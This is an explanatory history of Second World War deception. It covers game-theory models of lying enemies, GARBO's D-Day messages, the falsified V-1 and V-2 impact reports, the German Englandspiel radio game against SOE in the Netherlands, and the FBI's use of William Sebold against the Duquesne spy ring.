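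### When should an enemy stop telling the truth?

The calculation treats the agent's honesty as fixed, but a controlling service chooses when to lie. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) analyzes this choice with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what other people will do. In the model, a receiver repeatedly acts on messages from a better-informed sender. The sender may be a friend, who wants the receiver to do well, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. The receiver can judge which only by how reliable the sender has been.

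A hostile sender tells the truth while the stakes are low, which helps the receiver a little but keeps the sender credible. When the stakes are high enough, the sender lies and, in Sobel's phrase, cashes in on the reputation. The receiver then discovers the lie and stops listening. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who model a spy hiding what it knows, describe the same sequence in earlier work on reputation, where the sender first builds trust and then destroys it by exploiting it.

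Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, use a five-round example to explain why a receiver might go along with this. In each round, a board chooses between two candidates for a post. The safe candidate always gives the board a benefit of 0.5. The other gives it 1 by behaving well or 0 by behaving badly, and the board thinks there is a one-in-three chance that this candidate prefers to behave well. If there were only one round, the board would choose the safe candidate.

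With five rounds, even a bad candidate behaves well for the first three to keep the job. He behaves well half the time in the fourth and badly in the fifth. The board appoints him in each of the first four rounds. Its opinion of him does not improve during the first three, because good and bad candidates would have behaved the same way. It employs him because it expects him to behave well for now, whether he is good or bad.

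A sponsor can reason in the same way about an agent it half suspects. The reports are useful as long as even a controlled agent would be sending the truth, so it makes sense to keep using them but stop relying on them before the deception starts. But the controlling service knows much better than the sponsor when that will be. In 1944, for example, only the Allies knew when they planned to invade France.

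A lie exposes an enemy more reliably in Sobel's model than in real espionage. In the model, the receiver finds out whether each message was true, and a friend has no reason to send a false one, so a false message identifies its sender as an enemy. In espionage, an honest agent can be mistaken, and the sponsor may never find out what was true.

### Why would anyone believe an enemy about its plans?

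In *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, Crawford (2003) starts from the Normandy landings and asks why the Germans would take any notice of a message they knew came from an enemy. The Allies could invade at Calais or in Normandy, and the Germans had to decide which to defend. The Allies placed a fake army in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would invade at Calais.

According to standard game theory, the enemy should ignore what a controlled agent tells them. If two sides have opposite interests and a message takes no resources to send, any information in it helps the receiver and so hurts the sender. The sender is therefore better off sending an uninformative message. Yet people do fool their enemies, as Crawford points out in the lecture *Deceived while Rational* (2019).

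Crawford solves this by dropping the assumption that everyone reasons perfectly. In his model, some senders always tell the truth or always lie, and some receivers believe whatever they hear or assume the opposite. A rational sender can exploit such people. In some versions, the rational players fool the simpler ones but are never fooled themselves, so deception works only because the sender might be facing someone who is not fully rational.

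Another question in the lecture is why the Allies did not do the reverse and pretend to threaten Normandy while attacking Calais, the better prize. A small numerical version of the game suggests an answer. Suppose that attacking an undefended Calais is worth 2 to the Allies, attacking an undefended Normandy is worth 1, and attacking either when it is defended is worth −1. Germans who ignored every message would do best to defend Calais 60 per cent of the time, because losing it would hurt them more. A false threat to Calais therefore reinforced the Germans' existing inclination, while a false threat to Normandy would have had to overcome it.

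Military writers give similar advice without using algebra. In *Second World War Deception*, Bacon urges planners to build a deception on what the adversary already believes.

Crawford admits that the real history was much more complicated than the game. The fake army was a display by an enemy, as in Crawford's model, but the double agents' reports fit Sobel's model better, because the Germans believed these agents were loyal to them and had years of mostly accurate reports from them.

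### GARBO's messages in June 1944

In Operation Fortitude, the invasion deception, double agents misled the Germans through the details they reported and left out. They gave largely accurate accounts of the units in south-central England, mentioned few of the many troops in the south-west, and mixed real units with invented ones in the south-east. From these reports, German analysts concluded for themselves that the main Allied force was opposite the Pas de Calais, the French coast nearest to England. People are probably slower to doubt a conclusion they have worked out themselves than one a spy gives them.

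GARBO then sent two messages that show how the credibility budget worked. In the early hours of 6 June, his radio operator tried to warn the Germans that the invasion was coming. The warning was true, but the Allies had timed it too late for the Germans to use. As it happened, the German station in Madrid didn't answer for several hours, so GARBO could complain that he had risked his life to get the news out and nobody had been listening. The BBC's *The piece of paper that fooled Hitler* says the warning was meant to establish his credibility.

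GARBO's second message, on 9 June, falsely reported that the Normandy landings were a diversion to draw German forces away before the main attack. According to the BBC, he also claimed around this time that 75 divisions had been assembled in England before the landings. Coldspur's *The Mystery of the Undetected Radios (Part 8)* quotes a history of the operation as saying that Eisenhower, the Allied supreme commander, authorised the 9 June message and that it took two hours and two minutes to transmit.

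The Germans missed a warning sign in the length of the message. How a report arrives is evidence about its source, as is what it contains, and a controlled agent is much more likely than a genuine one to transmit for two hours without being arrested.

The Germans kept strong forces near Calais. According to a report by the Allied supreme command, reproduced by the Sons of Liberty Museum, no division of the German Fifteenth Army moved west from the Pas de Calais until 25 July, more than six weeks after the landings. After interrogating senior Germans, the Allies concluded that the threat from south-east England had kept the army there. Adolf Galland, who commanded Germany's fighter force, recalled that the high command delayed sending fighters to France because it thought for a time that Normandy was a feint.

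It is much harder to say how much of this GARBO caused. Ward's *Nazis thought D-Day landings were a feint* describes intercepted signals from early on 6 June, three days before GARBO's false message, when German commandants in the Pas de Calais and elsewhere along the coast were already preparing for landings in their own areas. GARBO was also one of several double agents whose reports agreed with the fake army and with what the Germans already expected. There is good evidence that the Germans believed in a second landing, but weaker evidence that they would have moved the Fifteenth Army if GARBO had stayed silent.

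After the second landing failed to arrive, the Germans told GARBO by radio that he had been awarded the Iron Cross, although Sobel's model implies that they should have stopped trusting him. His lie was about a plan, and the Allies' cover story was that they no longer needed to attack Calais because Normandy had gone so well. Unlike a false report about a factory, which stays false, a prediction about an enemy's intentions can fail without showing that the agent lied. This helps explain how GARBO kept his reputation after the most important lie of his career.

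### Where did the flying bombs land?

A week after the landings, Germany began firing V-1 flying bombs at London. The Germans needed to know where the bombs were falling to correct their aim, and they asked their agents. MI5 couldn't let the agents ignore such an obvious question. A true answer would help the Germans hit the centre of the city, and the Germans might catch a crude lie with an aerial photograph.

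The V-1s were falling two or three miles short of central London, mostly in the south and east. To keep the Germans from lengthening the range, the agents reported too many hits in the north and west and too few in the south and east. Around 22 June, only one in seven of the impacts they reported was south of the Thames, although three-quarters of the bombs had fallen there. Some V-1s carried radio transmitters that correctly showed they were falling short, but the Germans preferred to believe their agents.

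For the V-2 rockets that followed, the British made the false reports mostly from true details. An agent would name a place in central London with real damage, which an aerial photograph would confirm, but give the time at which a different rocket had landed five to eight miles short. The Germans knew when they had fired each rocket, so they would use the reported time to identify the one that had fallen short and conclude that it had hit central London.

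The scheme raised a moral problem that ordinary feed did not. Fewer people would die if the bombs fell outside the crowded centre, but some who did die would have lived if the Germans had corrected their aim. After a false report of damage in Southampton, the Germans had temporarily aimed some V-1s at ports on the south coast. Frederick Lindemann, Churchill's scientific adviser, went further and recommended reporting heavy losses there, to save hundreds of Londoners a week even though a few people in the ports would die.

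When the Cabinet learned of the deception in August, Home Secretary Herbert Morrison ruled against it. He argued that ministers had no right to decide that one person should die so that another might live. R. V. Jones, a physicist in British scientific intelligence, later wrote that he refused to stop without a written order. The order never came, and the deception continued.

Lindemann's case rests on the expected number of deaths, and Morrison's on who may choose the victims. Someone could also accept the London scheme and reject the Southampton one. In London the bombs were already falling short, and the agents discouraged the Germans from correcting their aim, while in Southampton the agents would have drawn bombs onto people who were not otherwise under attack. But silence or accurate reports would have exposed different Londoners to the bombs, so doing nothing was not neutral either.

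Nobody can say with much confidence how many lives the reports saved. From mid-January to mid-February 1945, the V-2s' average point of impact moved east by a couple of miles a week, away from the centre of London, and more than half of those aimed at the city landed outside its civil defence region. The British wanted this, but the V-2 was inaccurate, and the V-1s had fallen short before any agent reported on them. Any estimate has to assume how the Germans would have corrected their aim with better information. Their decision to disregard the V-1 transmitters is the best sign that the agents' reports influenced it.

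### Why officials hold back good material

Departments have good reason to refuse requests for feed, because a true secret certainly helps the enemy, while the deception it is supposed to support may never happen. Early in the war, British officials were reluctant to release even fairly harmless information.

Begoum also warns officers against answers that lead the sponsor to expect material the controlling service could keep supplying only by revealing too much. If an agent supplies one page of a manual, the sponsor will ask for the rest. The service must then either release more than it intended or have a successful agent suddenly fail. Begoum therefore advises against using any build-up material on sensitive subjects, even when the agent could plausibly have obtained it.

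KGB officers had a more personal reason to hold back. Orleans describes an institutional bias against releasing true material, made worse by the fear that a superior might later judge it too sensitive and punish whoever had approved it. Aldrich Ames, the CIA officer who spied for the KGB, said after his arrest that nobody in the Soviet military would sign for the release of even a worthless document, because they were afraid of facing "some Stalinlike tribunal" a few months later and being shot for treason.

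The KGB also feared that a dangle with valuable information might use it to defect, since a Western service would pay well for it. The KGB staff sent as dangles usually claimed only occasional access to anything interesting. Begoum's 1962 account describes Soviet services as willing to sacrifice good information, while Orleans is writing about the 1980s, so practice may have changed. The KGB may also have always made exceptions for its most important agents.

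This caution protects secrets but makes controlled agents easier to recognise. If an enemy's dangles never bring anything valuable, the service they approach can treat valuable information as a sign that a source is genuine. This test works only until the enemy changes its policy, as the KGB did in 1987 when it let Aleksandr Zhomov give the CIA accurate and important material.

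## Why did London keep sending agents to a Dutch network the Germans controlled?

From March 1942 German counterintelligence ran a radio game in the occupied Netherlands, using captured agents' radios and codes to deceive the British organisation that had sent the agents. The Germans called the operation North Pole, and the Dutch call it the Englandspiel (England game). For more than a year, British aircraft dropped agents and weapons to people who worked for the Germans.

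The Germans deceived the Special Operations Executive (SOE), which Britain had created in July 1940 to support sabotage and resistance in occupied Europe. SOE was separate from MI6, which regarded it as a nuisance.

### How the Germans reached the first radio operators

Two Germans ran the operation. Hermann Giskes, who headed the Abwehr's counter-espionage section in the Netherlands, wrote the messages. Joseph Schreieder, of the security police and the SD (the SS intelligence service), arrested and questioned the agents, because the Abwehr had no power to arrest Dutch civilians. According to an Abwehr summary described in the CIA's *North Pole Documents* (1964), their cooperation was ideal, and such a long operation would have been impossible without it.

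The Germans first needed the British codes. In August 1941 they arrested Hans Zomer, an MI6 radio operator who had kept old messages in both coded and plain form. Ernst May, a German code expert, used them to work out the coding system, which SOE also used. In February 1942 a second MI6 operator, Willem van der Reyden, told him more about it. The Germans tried to deceive MI6 with both men's radios but failed. MI6 broke off contact when van der Reyden left out his security check.

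SOE radio operator Huub Lauwers parachuted into the Netherlands in November 1941 with Thijs Taconis, a saboteur. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, a history of the affair, they wore identical clothes, their identity cards were badly forged, and their coins were no longer valid. Lauwers's radio didn't work until a student found a faulty switch, and he first made radio contact with London in January.

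Meanwhile, Taconis was looking for recruits and met a reserve officer who trusted George Ridderhof, an Abwehr informer. Ridderhof reported that two agents from London were expecting weapons deliveries. Giskes didn't believe him and told him to go to the North Pole with his story, so the operation became known as North Pole. The story was true, and Ridderhof offered a lorry to collect the first delivery.

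By then German direction-finders had traced the radio to The Hague. On 6 March 1942 the Germans arrested Lauwers, who was carrying three unsent coded messages. They arrested Taconis three days later.

### What Lauwers sent and how SOE read it

SOE allowed captured operators to give up their codes and even to transmit for the enemy, as long as they kept their security checks secret. The operator might then stay alive, and London would know what had happened. Becker and Becker (2024), in *Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen*, reproduce a 1949 British explanation of how this was supposed to work. Each agent had a true check and a bluff check, and could reveal the bluff check under interrogation. Every message after that would contain the bluff check but not the true one.

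Lauwers's true check was a deliberate mistake in every sixteenth letter. In a message beginning "please send more explosives", for example, the sixteenth letter is the x, so he might have written "ekplosives". The Germans knew that British operators used checks, so he could not say he had none. He told them that his was to misspell "stop" as "stip" or "step". Anyone in London who counted the letters would find the mistakes in the wrong places.

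In mid-March Lauwers sent the three messages he had coded before his arrest. They contained the true check, so the first messages SOE received from the captured radio looked genuine. Around 19 March he sent the first message the Germans had written, without the true check. MI6, which handled SOE's radio traffic until that July, noticed that the check was missing and told SOE.

Major Charles Blizard, head of SOE's Dutch section, kept the contact open. Lauwers had included the check correctly in all 17 messages he sent while free, but Blizard blamed its later absence on poor equipment, nerves, forgetfulness or interference. *De kettingreactie in het Englandspiel* (van Rietschoten, 2011) says SOE also thought that Lauwers's information could not have come from the Germans and that his group had received its first weapons.

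Blizard's excuse was reasonable for one message, but not for a long series. Even if a free operator forgot the check a quarter of the time, the chance of his forgetting it five times in a row would be only about one in a thousand. SOE's staff missed this because they investigated each missing check separately and kept no record of the pattern.

In 1949 the British gave the Dutch three reasons for ignoring the checks: interference often made them impossible to detect, agents forgot them, and experience in other countries had shown that a missing check proved little. Lauwers told the Dutch inquiry that SOE's instructors had stressed the checks as the way for an agent to show that he was not free. MI6 also worked with nervous operators and poor radios, yet it broke contact when its agents' checks were missing.

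Lauwers misread SOE in turn. It postponed the arrival of an agent, and the supplies it dropped were meagre. He took this as a sign that the British had understood his warning and were deceiving the Germans, which encouraged him to continue.

Lauwers later said that he had also sent the word "caught", first in fragments among the operators' procedure signals and then in full. He said that in August 1942 he hid "worked with Jerry" in the meaningless letters that padded the start and end of a message. The Dutch official historian Loe de Jong thought this could easily have gone unnoticed, because one person wrote down the letters and another decoded them, probably ignoring the padding. The British burned the telegrams after the war, so nobody can confirm that Lauwers sent these warnings. The evidence for the missing checks is better, because a later head of the Dutch section acknowledged them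 in 1945.

### Drops straight into captivity

On the night of 27 March 1942, SOE dropped an agent, Nol Baatsen. Ridderhof was waiting for him with the correct password. The Germans told Baatsen that somebody in London had betrayed him, and he was so shocked that he told them about his mission and training. The Germans used what he said to convince the next prisoner that they already knew everything. They could name the instructors at the training school and describe the colour of a classroom wall, so many prisoners concluded that they had nothing left to protect.

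Other agents who arrived that spring remained free for a few weeks, until SOE's orders exposed them. In late April SOE radioed Lauwers with an order for Taconis to contact another agent through a tobacconist in Haarlem. Schreieder got the tobacconist's name from the jailed Taconis, found the address in the telephone directory and sent a Dutch policeman posing as a member of the resistance. The Germans arrested two agents the next day, and one of them revealed a meeting planned for 1 May. By 9 May they had caught six, including Han Jordaan, a radio operator.

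Soon the Germans no longer had to search for agents. Pilots had trouble finding the drop zones, so SOE relied on reception committees, groups on the ground who marked them with lights. SOE arranged the drops through radios that the Germans controlled, so the Germans provided the committees. Two Dutch policemen, Leo Poos and Marten Slagter, would chat with the new arrivals before handcuffing them. Trix Terwindt, who landed in February 1943 to set up an escape route for airmen, had been warned about both men by name but did not know what they looked like, and she gave them her list of contacts.

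Many agents brought another radio and code, which gave the Germans a new channel and made the network look larger. The main British scheme, the Plan for Holland, called for 1,070 saboteurs to attack German communications when the Allies invaded. Its leader, George Jambroes, arrived in June 1942 carrying an uncoded copy of the plan. From then on the Germans knew what progress SOE expected and could report that progress to London.

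Sabotage was harder to fake. When SOE ordered an attack on a naval radio station at Kootwijk, the Germans fired blanks for a few minutes and reported that Taconis's men had run into a minefield. They also had Dutch newspapers announce a failed attack, and SOE awarded Taconis a decoration. In August 1943 the Germans blew up an old barge loaded with wrecked aircraft in Rotterdam and claimed it as a success for the saboteurs. But they would not destroy the canal locks that SOE wanted two other agents to attack, so Giskes stopped using those agents' radio and let SOE think the two had been arrested or gone into hiding.

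### Two years of warnings

In May 1942, soon after capturing Jordaan, the Germans sent a message in his name without his security check. SOE noticed this warning but treated it as carelessness, and replied that he should teach a new operator to use the check and not forget his own. The Germans learned of their mistake from the reply and then got the check from Jordaan.

By that summer, people outside the Dutch section were worried too. François van 't Sant, a former head of Dutch intelligence in London, reportedly began telling the Dutch queen and prime minister in June that everything in the Netherlands was going too easily, but they paid little attention. Lashmar and Staerck (1998) report in *Spy fiasco cost Britain 50 agents* that, according to SOE's own post-mortem, someone raised serious doubts about the network in July, but the head of the Dutch section ignored them. The post-mortem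 criticised SOE for failing to test its suspicions. Later in July, Gerard van Hemert arrived and refused to give the Germans his security check. SOE noted that his messages lacked it but kept answering them.

Another sign was that no agents returned to Britain. Seymour Bingham, who replaced Blizard in September 1942, pressed for Jambroes to return to report in person. In November the Germans reported that Jambroes had died in a gunfight. Bingham chose Karel Beukema toe Water as his successor, without knowing that he was also a prisoner. When SOE asked for him, the Germans said that he too had died, in France. A supposed saboteur called Fred also never arrived, and the Germans said he had been arrested in Paris. Bingham considered each story separately, and each was believable in wartime.

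Early in 1943 Leo Marks, SOE's young head of codes, noticed that every message from the Dutch agents was perfectly coded, according to *The lighter side of sabotage* (Rouse, 1998), a review of his memoir. About a fifth of the messages from SOE's agents in other countries could not be deciphered at first, because frightened or hurried operators made mistakes. Marks concluded that German experts were coding the Dutch messages in comfortable offices. If the Dutch operators had made mistakes as often as the others, they would have sent twenty good messages in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, and fifty in a row about once in 70,000 tries.

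Unusually careful operators might have explained why the Dutch messages contained so few mistakes, so Marks set a trap. He sent a muddled message that only an expert could decipher. A genuine agent would almost certainly have asked him to repeat it, but nobody did. His superiors remained unconvinced. Marks's first report is missing from the archives, so the story depends heavily on a memoir he published more than fifty years later. If he remembered correctly, the Dutch messages can hardly have been as garbled as the British claimed in 1949, although interference could still have hidden the single wrong letter that served as a security check.

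The Dutch were the first to stop supplying agents. Colonel Mattheus de Bruijne, whose office provided recruits for SOE, refused to send more from the end of May 1943, because none had returned and he was hearing of more and more arrests. The last three agents of the Plan for Holland had landed on the night of 21 May. That month, an SOE memo described the sabotage organisation as complete, with 62 cells and about 420 men.

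The Air Ministry also became suspicious in June. The RAF was losing more than 10 per cent of its aircraft on these flights, when 1 to 3 per cent was normal. Strong German air defences could have explained the losses, and weapons drops continued for a time before the RAF suspended them. TracesOfWar puts the total loss at 12 aircraft and 83 men, while Lashmar and Staerck count 11 aircraft.

Pieter Dourlein, one of the captured agents, smuggled a message out of prison reporting that the Germans had arrested eight parachutists. MI6 received it on 23 June and told the Dutch, who told SOE. But as Becker and Becker explain, SOE mainly investigated whether the source was reliable. De Bruijne believed that some agents had been caught but still thought the organisation existed. In August the Germans strengthened that belief by letting a Dutch sergeant, Knoppers, travel to England. He thought he was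 working for the resistance and did not know that Giskes and Schreieder had written the reports he carried. Bingham took his arrival as a sign that all was well.

At the end of August Dourlein and another agent, Ben Ubbink, squeezed through the windows above their cell doors and climbed down a rope made from bed straps. They reached Switzerland in November, and the Dutch military attaché told London that the Germans controlled the entire organisation. Giskes had prepared for this by sending London a message right after the escape, saying that the Gestapo had turned the two men and that they were on their way to England as German spies.

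De Bruijne believed Dourlein and Ubbink, but his British colleague did not. A new investigation by SOE, MI5 and MI6 found that something was seriously wrong in the Netherlands, but the investigators still suspected the two men who had told them so. SOE detained and interrogated them when they reached London in February 1944. A British minister later told Parliament that they had been held from 27 May to 20 June as a precaution during the invasion of France (Hansard, 1953). Some caution was reasonable, because the Germans might well have staged an escape, but SOE had been much less strict about checking radio messages from the Netherlands.

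### The last message and the dead

Three more prisoners escaped in November 1943. The next day Giskes wrote that the operation, which still had 11 radios, was practically hopeless, and blamed his German rivals for the lapse. SOE's messages were also increasingly meaningless.

On 1 April 1944 Giskes sent a farewell in uncoded English to "Messrs Blunt, Bingham and Successors Ltd" (Blunt was Blizard's cover name). He complained that they were trying to do business in the Netherlands without his help and promised future visitors "the same care and result as all those you sent before". Giskes wrote in his memoir that the message went out on four radios that day. According to the Abwehr papers examined by the CIA, it went out on one radio on 1 April and another on 3 April, and part of it went out on a third on 4 April before London refused further contact. Giskes had wanted to add that the prisoners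 were alive, but his superiors forbade it.

He had also obtained a written guarantee from Himmler's headquarters that the prisoners would not be killed. But in September 1944 the SS murdered forty Dutch agents at the Mauthausen concentration camp, most of whom had been caught through the Englandspiel. Others died elsewhere. *Counter-Espionage*, The Spectator's 1953 review of his memoir, accepts that he was not directly responsible for these deaths.

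Becker and Becker say the Germans captured 51 agents dropped by SOE. Lashmar and Staerck, using British files, say 56 were sent by October 1943, of whom the Germans met 43 on landing and only eight survived. They say 36 were killed at Mauthausen. Van Rietschoten compares lists of 61 and 73 names and says they differ partly because some compilers included MI6 agents or people only indirectly involved. De Jong's total of 130 dead also includes people outside SOE, since the Germans used the radios to penetrate the Dutch resistance. One operation against a committee of politicians led to more than 150 arrests.

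TracesOfWar counts 95 drops, which delivered 570 containers to the Germans, including about 15 tonnes of explosives, 2,300 pistols, 75 radios, other weapons and money. These figures are approximate, because the CIA found that the weapons totals in the Abwehr's summary and Schreieder's memoir differed widely. The number of radios the Germans used in the deception is also uncertain. The Spectator's reviewer, following Giskes, gives at least 14 over the whole operation, and Lashmar and Staerck give 18 by April 1943.

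### The same trick in France

The Germans also ran radio games against SOE in France. In June 1943 they captured Gilbert Norman, a radio operator for the important Prosper network. The first message they sent in his name lacked his true check, and SOE told him off for forgetting it, as it had done with Jordaan a year earlier. The Germans then got the check from Norman. They used another captured radio to invent a resistance network, and SOE sent it six agents and fifteen deliveries of supplies.

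But SOE had better ways to investigate in France. In July 1943 it sent an officer, Nicolas Bodington, to Paris to find out what had happened to Prosper. The Germans captured the radio operator who travelled with him, but Bodington came home. He had met agents who were still free, which encouraged SOE to continue. In May 1944 SOE asked to speak by radio-telephone to an agent it suspected was a prisoner. An officer in an aircraft overhead immediately realised the voice was somebody else's. SOE made its last drop to a controlled network in France later that month.

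According to TracesOfWar, one French radio game lasted ten months and a Belgian one lasted six. The Dutch game could last longer because the country was so isolated. Small aircraft could not secretly land there to collect people, and until 1943 the little news that reached London was often more than a month old. SOE therefore had almost no evidence about its own network except the radio messages.

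### Incompetence or sacrifice?

Many people in the Netherlands could not believe that so many mistakes were accidental. Some suspected a traitor in London. Others thought the British had known about the captured radios and sacrificed the agents to mislead the Germans. Lauwers believed this for the rest of his life. In 1949 a former head of British naval intelligence also hinted that a double agent might have been behind the affair. The Foreign Office checked with MI6, which said that Schreieder had never worked for Britain.

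In a 2003 doctoral thesis, Jo Wolters made the most careful case that the agents were deliberately sacrificed. Wolters argued that MI6 and the Double Cross system's Twenty Committee learned of Lauwers's arrest and decided to exploit it without telling SOE's Dutch section. They supposedly wanted to keep German troops in the west to relieve pressure on the Soviet Union, and later to make the Germans expect a landing near Calais.

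This theory would explain why the drops continued despite the missing checks. Some common objections also do not refute it. For example, the Dutch section's shock and its confident memos show only that the section was deceived, which Wolters accepts.

The timing is a bigger problem. The Allies did not choose a landing site until 1943, so the game cannot have begun as part of the Calais deception. By mid-1942 the Germans knew that they controlled the supposed secret army, so they had no reason to keep extra troops in the Netherlands to fight it. Sending more agents would have added little to the deception. No document showing a British plan has emerged. The British destroyed SOE's telegrams, which makes this absence less conclusive, but they destroyed telegrams from other countries too. Becker and Becker reject Wolters's conclusions, arguing that Wolters relied on unproven assumptions and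 ignored contrary evidence.

A Dutch parliamentary inquiry had already considered the affair, questioning more than two hundred Dutch witnesses between 1948 and 1950 about the secret services and links with the occupied Netherlands. Its chairman, Leendert Donker, also interviewed British officers, but the Foreign Office and MI6 controlled whom he met and allowed the officers to withhold information. The inquiry reported in July 1950 that there had been no treason, but that the British and Dutch services had made serious mistakes. The British preferred to call theirs "errors of judgement". The inquiry also found that the Germans had learned nothing about the Allied invasion from controlling the network.

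Most later historians, including De Jong and SOE's official historian, M. R. D. Foot, agree that the Germans were skilful and the people in London incompetent. Foot persuaded Pieter Hans Hoets, a prominent supporter of the sacrifice theory, to abandon it. Van der Mandele, an economist who wrote about the affair, suggests that "tunnel vision" describes the problem better than stupidity, and notes that other SOE sections also missed signs that the Germans had captured their radios. The French case supports this, since SOE made the same mistake with Norman's security check as with Jordaan's.

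Case officers are usually reluctant to doubt their own agents, but SOE also had a practical reason for not wanting to know that the Germans controlled the network. MI6 wanted to take over SOE, and the armed forces questioned whether it deserved aircraft. Rouse attributes the disaster to SOE's fear for its survival rather than to stupidity. The fear was justified, because when the truth emerged, the military chiefs again challenged SOE's independence, and it barely survived.

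## How did one double agent expose the Duquesne spy ring?

The Abwehr fell for a controlled radio two years before it deceived SOE in the same way in the Netherlands. From May 1940 to June 1941, it sent orders and money to William Sebold, a spy in New York who was working for the FBI. Other German spies brought Sebold their secrets to send to Germany. With his help, the FBI secured the convictions of 33 people, the most in any American espionage case. The network became known as the Duquesne ring, after Frederick Duquesne, a South African who had spied for Germany since the First World War.

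### A reluctant recruit

Sebold was born in Mülheim, in western Germany. He emigrated in the 1920s, became an American citizen in 1936 and worked at an aircraft factory in California. Early in 1939 he returned to Germany to visit his mother. When he landed in Hamburg, a Gestapo man told him that someone would visit him to ask what he knew about American aircraft plants.

The visitors came in September. One was Nikolaus Ritter, the Abwehr officer who also ran Arthur Owens, MI5's double agent SNOW. They threatened Sebold's family and said they would tell American officials that he had hidden a German jail term when he applied for citizenship. He gave in, and the Abwehr trained him in Hamburg for seven weeks.

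Before leaving Germany, Sebold went to the American consulate in Cologne, explained that the Germans had blackmailed him, and offered to work with the FBI. In *The First Victory*, Batvinis (2020) places this conversation in Genoa, where Sebold boarded his ship. In either case, the FBI knew about him before he reached New York on 8 February 1940, and one of its agents met him when he arrived.

Sebold took five tiny photographs out of the back of his wristwatch. They contained instructions for building a radio that could reach Germany, and orders for three spies: Duquesne, a shop owner called Lilly Stein, and Everett Roeder, an engineer at a company that made military instruments. The Abwehr had also told Sebold to contact Herman Lang, who worked for the manufacturer of the Norden bombsight, a secret American device for aiming bombs.

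The FBI agents found all this hard to believe. One later recalled that it made no sense to choose a head spy who did not want to be a spy, and then give him the names of the others. But the FBI could check the names. Within weeks Sebold had won the confidence of all four people and established that they worked for the Abwehr. The Germans had known the bombsight's secrets since 1938, so Lang had already done his damage.

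### What the FBI sent to Hamburg

Sebold had orders to find an amateur radio operator, and the FBI supplied one of its own. Its agents spent three months collecting parts and set up a station in a bungalow at Centerport, on Long Island. On 18 May 1940, after several failed attempts, the station in Hamburg answered. Batvinis counts more than seven hundred messages in both directions over the next fourteen months, while other accounts give about three hundred sent and two hundred received.

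The Germans asked for monthly aircraft production, shipments of planes to Britain, and the routes and sailing dates of Atlantic convoys. A secret committee decided what Sebold could tell them, much as the Twenty Committee later did in Britain. It allowed him to send some convoy details once the ships had had time to change course.

The FBI had an unusual source of material to feed to the Germans, because real spies were collecting it. When Roeder or Duquesne gave Sebold a report for Hamburg, the FBI read it first and could withhold or change it. But if it did so every time, the spies would wonder why Hamburg never mentioned their best work.

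The FBI controlled the ring's main radio link, but the spies had other ways to send material and still did harm. A steward on the Pan American flying boats could get documents from New York to Lisbon in 24 hours, and crewmen on several ships worked as couriers. In 1942 Admiral Canaris, the head of the Abwehr, listed valuable items that Duquesne had supplied, including gas masks and leak-proof fuel tanks.

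### Why so many spies came to one office

The Abwehr struggled to pay its American agents. One of them told Sebold he had lost interest in spying because Germany was sending less money. In 1940 the Abwehr asked Sebold for ideas, and he suggested setting up a business, the Diesel Research Company, so that a German-controlled firm could wire funds to its New York bank account. The Abwehr agreed in November, which made Sebold its paymaster as well as its radio link. According to The Pittsburgh Press' *Nazis Pay F.B.I. for Bogus Spy Radio Reports* (1941), prosecutors said that $13,825 reached the FBI this way over sixteen months.

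The FBI rented three adjoining rooms near Times Square. Sebold received his visitors in one, while German-speaking agents next door listened through headphones and filmed through a two-way mirror. On his first visit, Duquesne opened chests, looked around the mirrors and asked where the microphones were. Once satisfied, he pulled documents out of his sock, including a drawing of a new light tank and a photograph of an army rifle.

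Duquesne had been very hard to follow. He switched between local and express trains, went all the way around in revolving doors, and once confronted an FBI agent and told him to stop following him. The FBI no longer had to follow him once he began coming to the office, where a camera filmed him delivering reports and collecting his pay.

Batvinis says the visitors came from four separate espionage rings. An intelligence service keeps its rings apart so that a traitor in one can name only the people in that ring. If these four had been the same size and been kept apart, a traitor in one would have exposed about eight people. Because they shared a radio and a paymaster, one man was able to expose 33.

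Some of the spies also led Sebold to others. A musician named Heinrich Stade arranged for him to meet Paul Bante, who later brought him dynamite and detonators. Carl Reuper, a factory inspector who already had access to another secret radio, came to ask about Sebold's as well. In October 1940 Hamburg radioed that Roeder should meet an "E. Satoz" at a Japanese club in New York. Satoz turned out to be Takeo Ezima, a Japanese naval officer, which gave the FBI proof that German and Japanese intelligence were working together.

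The Abwehr had practical reasons for this arrangement. Each extra transmitter needs an operator and gives direction-finders another signal to trace, and each separate payment needs a courier. But the arrangement also made the network depend on one intermediary, whom the Abwehr had recruited with threats.

### The trial

In March 1941 the FBI arrested Paul Fehse, who organised the ring's reporting on shipping, because he was about to escape by ship to Lisbon. The Abwehr continued to trust Sebold. The FBI arrested most of the others at the end of June.

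Nineteen of the 33 pleaded guilty. The other fourteen went on trial in Brooklyn in September. Sebold testified, and the jury watched the films. Shortly before midnight on 12 December, the day after Germany declared war on the United States, the jury found all fourteen guilty. On 2 January 1942 the judge imposed sentences totalling more than 300 years. Duquesne and Lang received 18 years each, Roeder 16 and Stein 10. Some minor members, who had pleaded guilty only to acting as unregistered foreign agents, got 18 months or less.

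An appeal court overturned one of the espionage convictions. Edmund Heine, a former Ford manager, had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry that he compiled from magazines, trade catalogues, letters to manufacturers and exhibits at the New York World's Fair. In *United States v. Heine*, the appeal judge, Hand (1945), ruled that sending abroad what anyone could lawfully publish at home was not espionage. He upheld Heine's other conviction, for conspiring to act as an unregistered agent, because the secretive way Heine posted his reports showed whom he was working for. All 33 defendants therefore still had at least one conviction.

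An article from the National Endowment for the Humanities argues that Heine's case shows how little espionage threatened the American war effort. The case does suggest that the total of 33 makes the ring look more dangerous than it was, but it has no bearing on the cases of Lang and Roeder, who gave Germany secret military designs.

### Prosecution or lasting control?

The trial destroyed the radio channel. In September 1941 newspapers carried United Press' *FBI Builds, Runs Radio Station As Secret German Agent*, which reported Sebold's testimony, so anyone in Hamburg could learn how the FBI had run the station. Sebold had to move to California under a new name and lived in fear of revenge. MI5, by contrast, hid the arrests of the spies it wanted to use.

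The FBI had less freedom than MI5. The United States was at peace until December 1941, so the FBI could not hold spies in secret or make them choose between cooperation and execution. Meanwhile, the people who visited Sebold were free and still stealing secrets. Each month the FBI waited, it gathered more evidence, but Roeder had access to more designs. The FBI could have arrested the others and kept Sebold's role secret, but it would have lost its main witness, and Sebold's handlers in Hamburg would have wondered why only he was still free.

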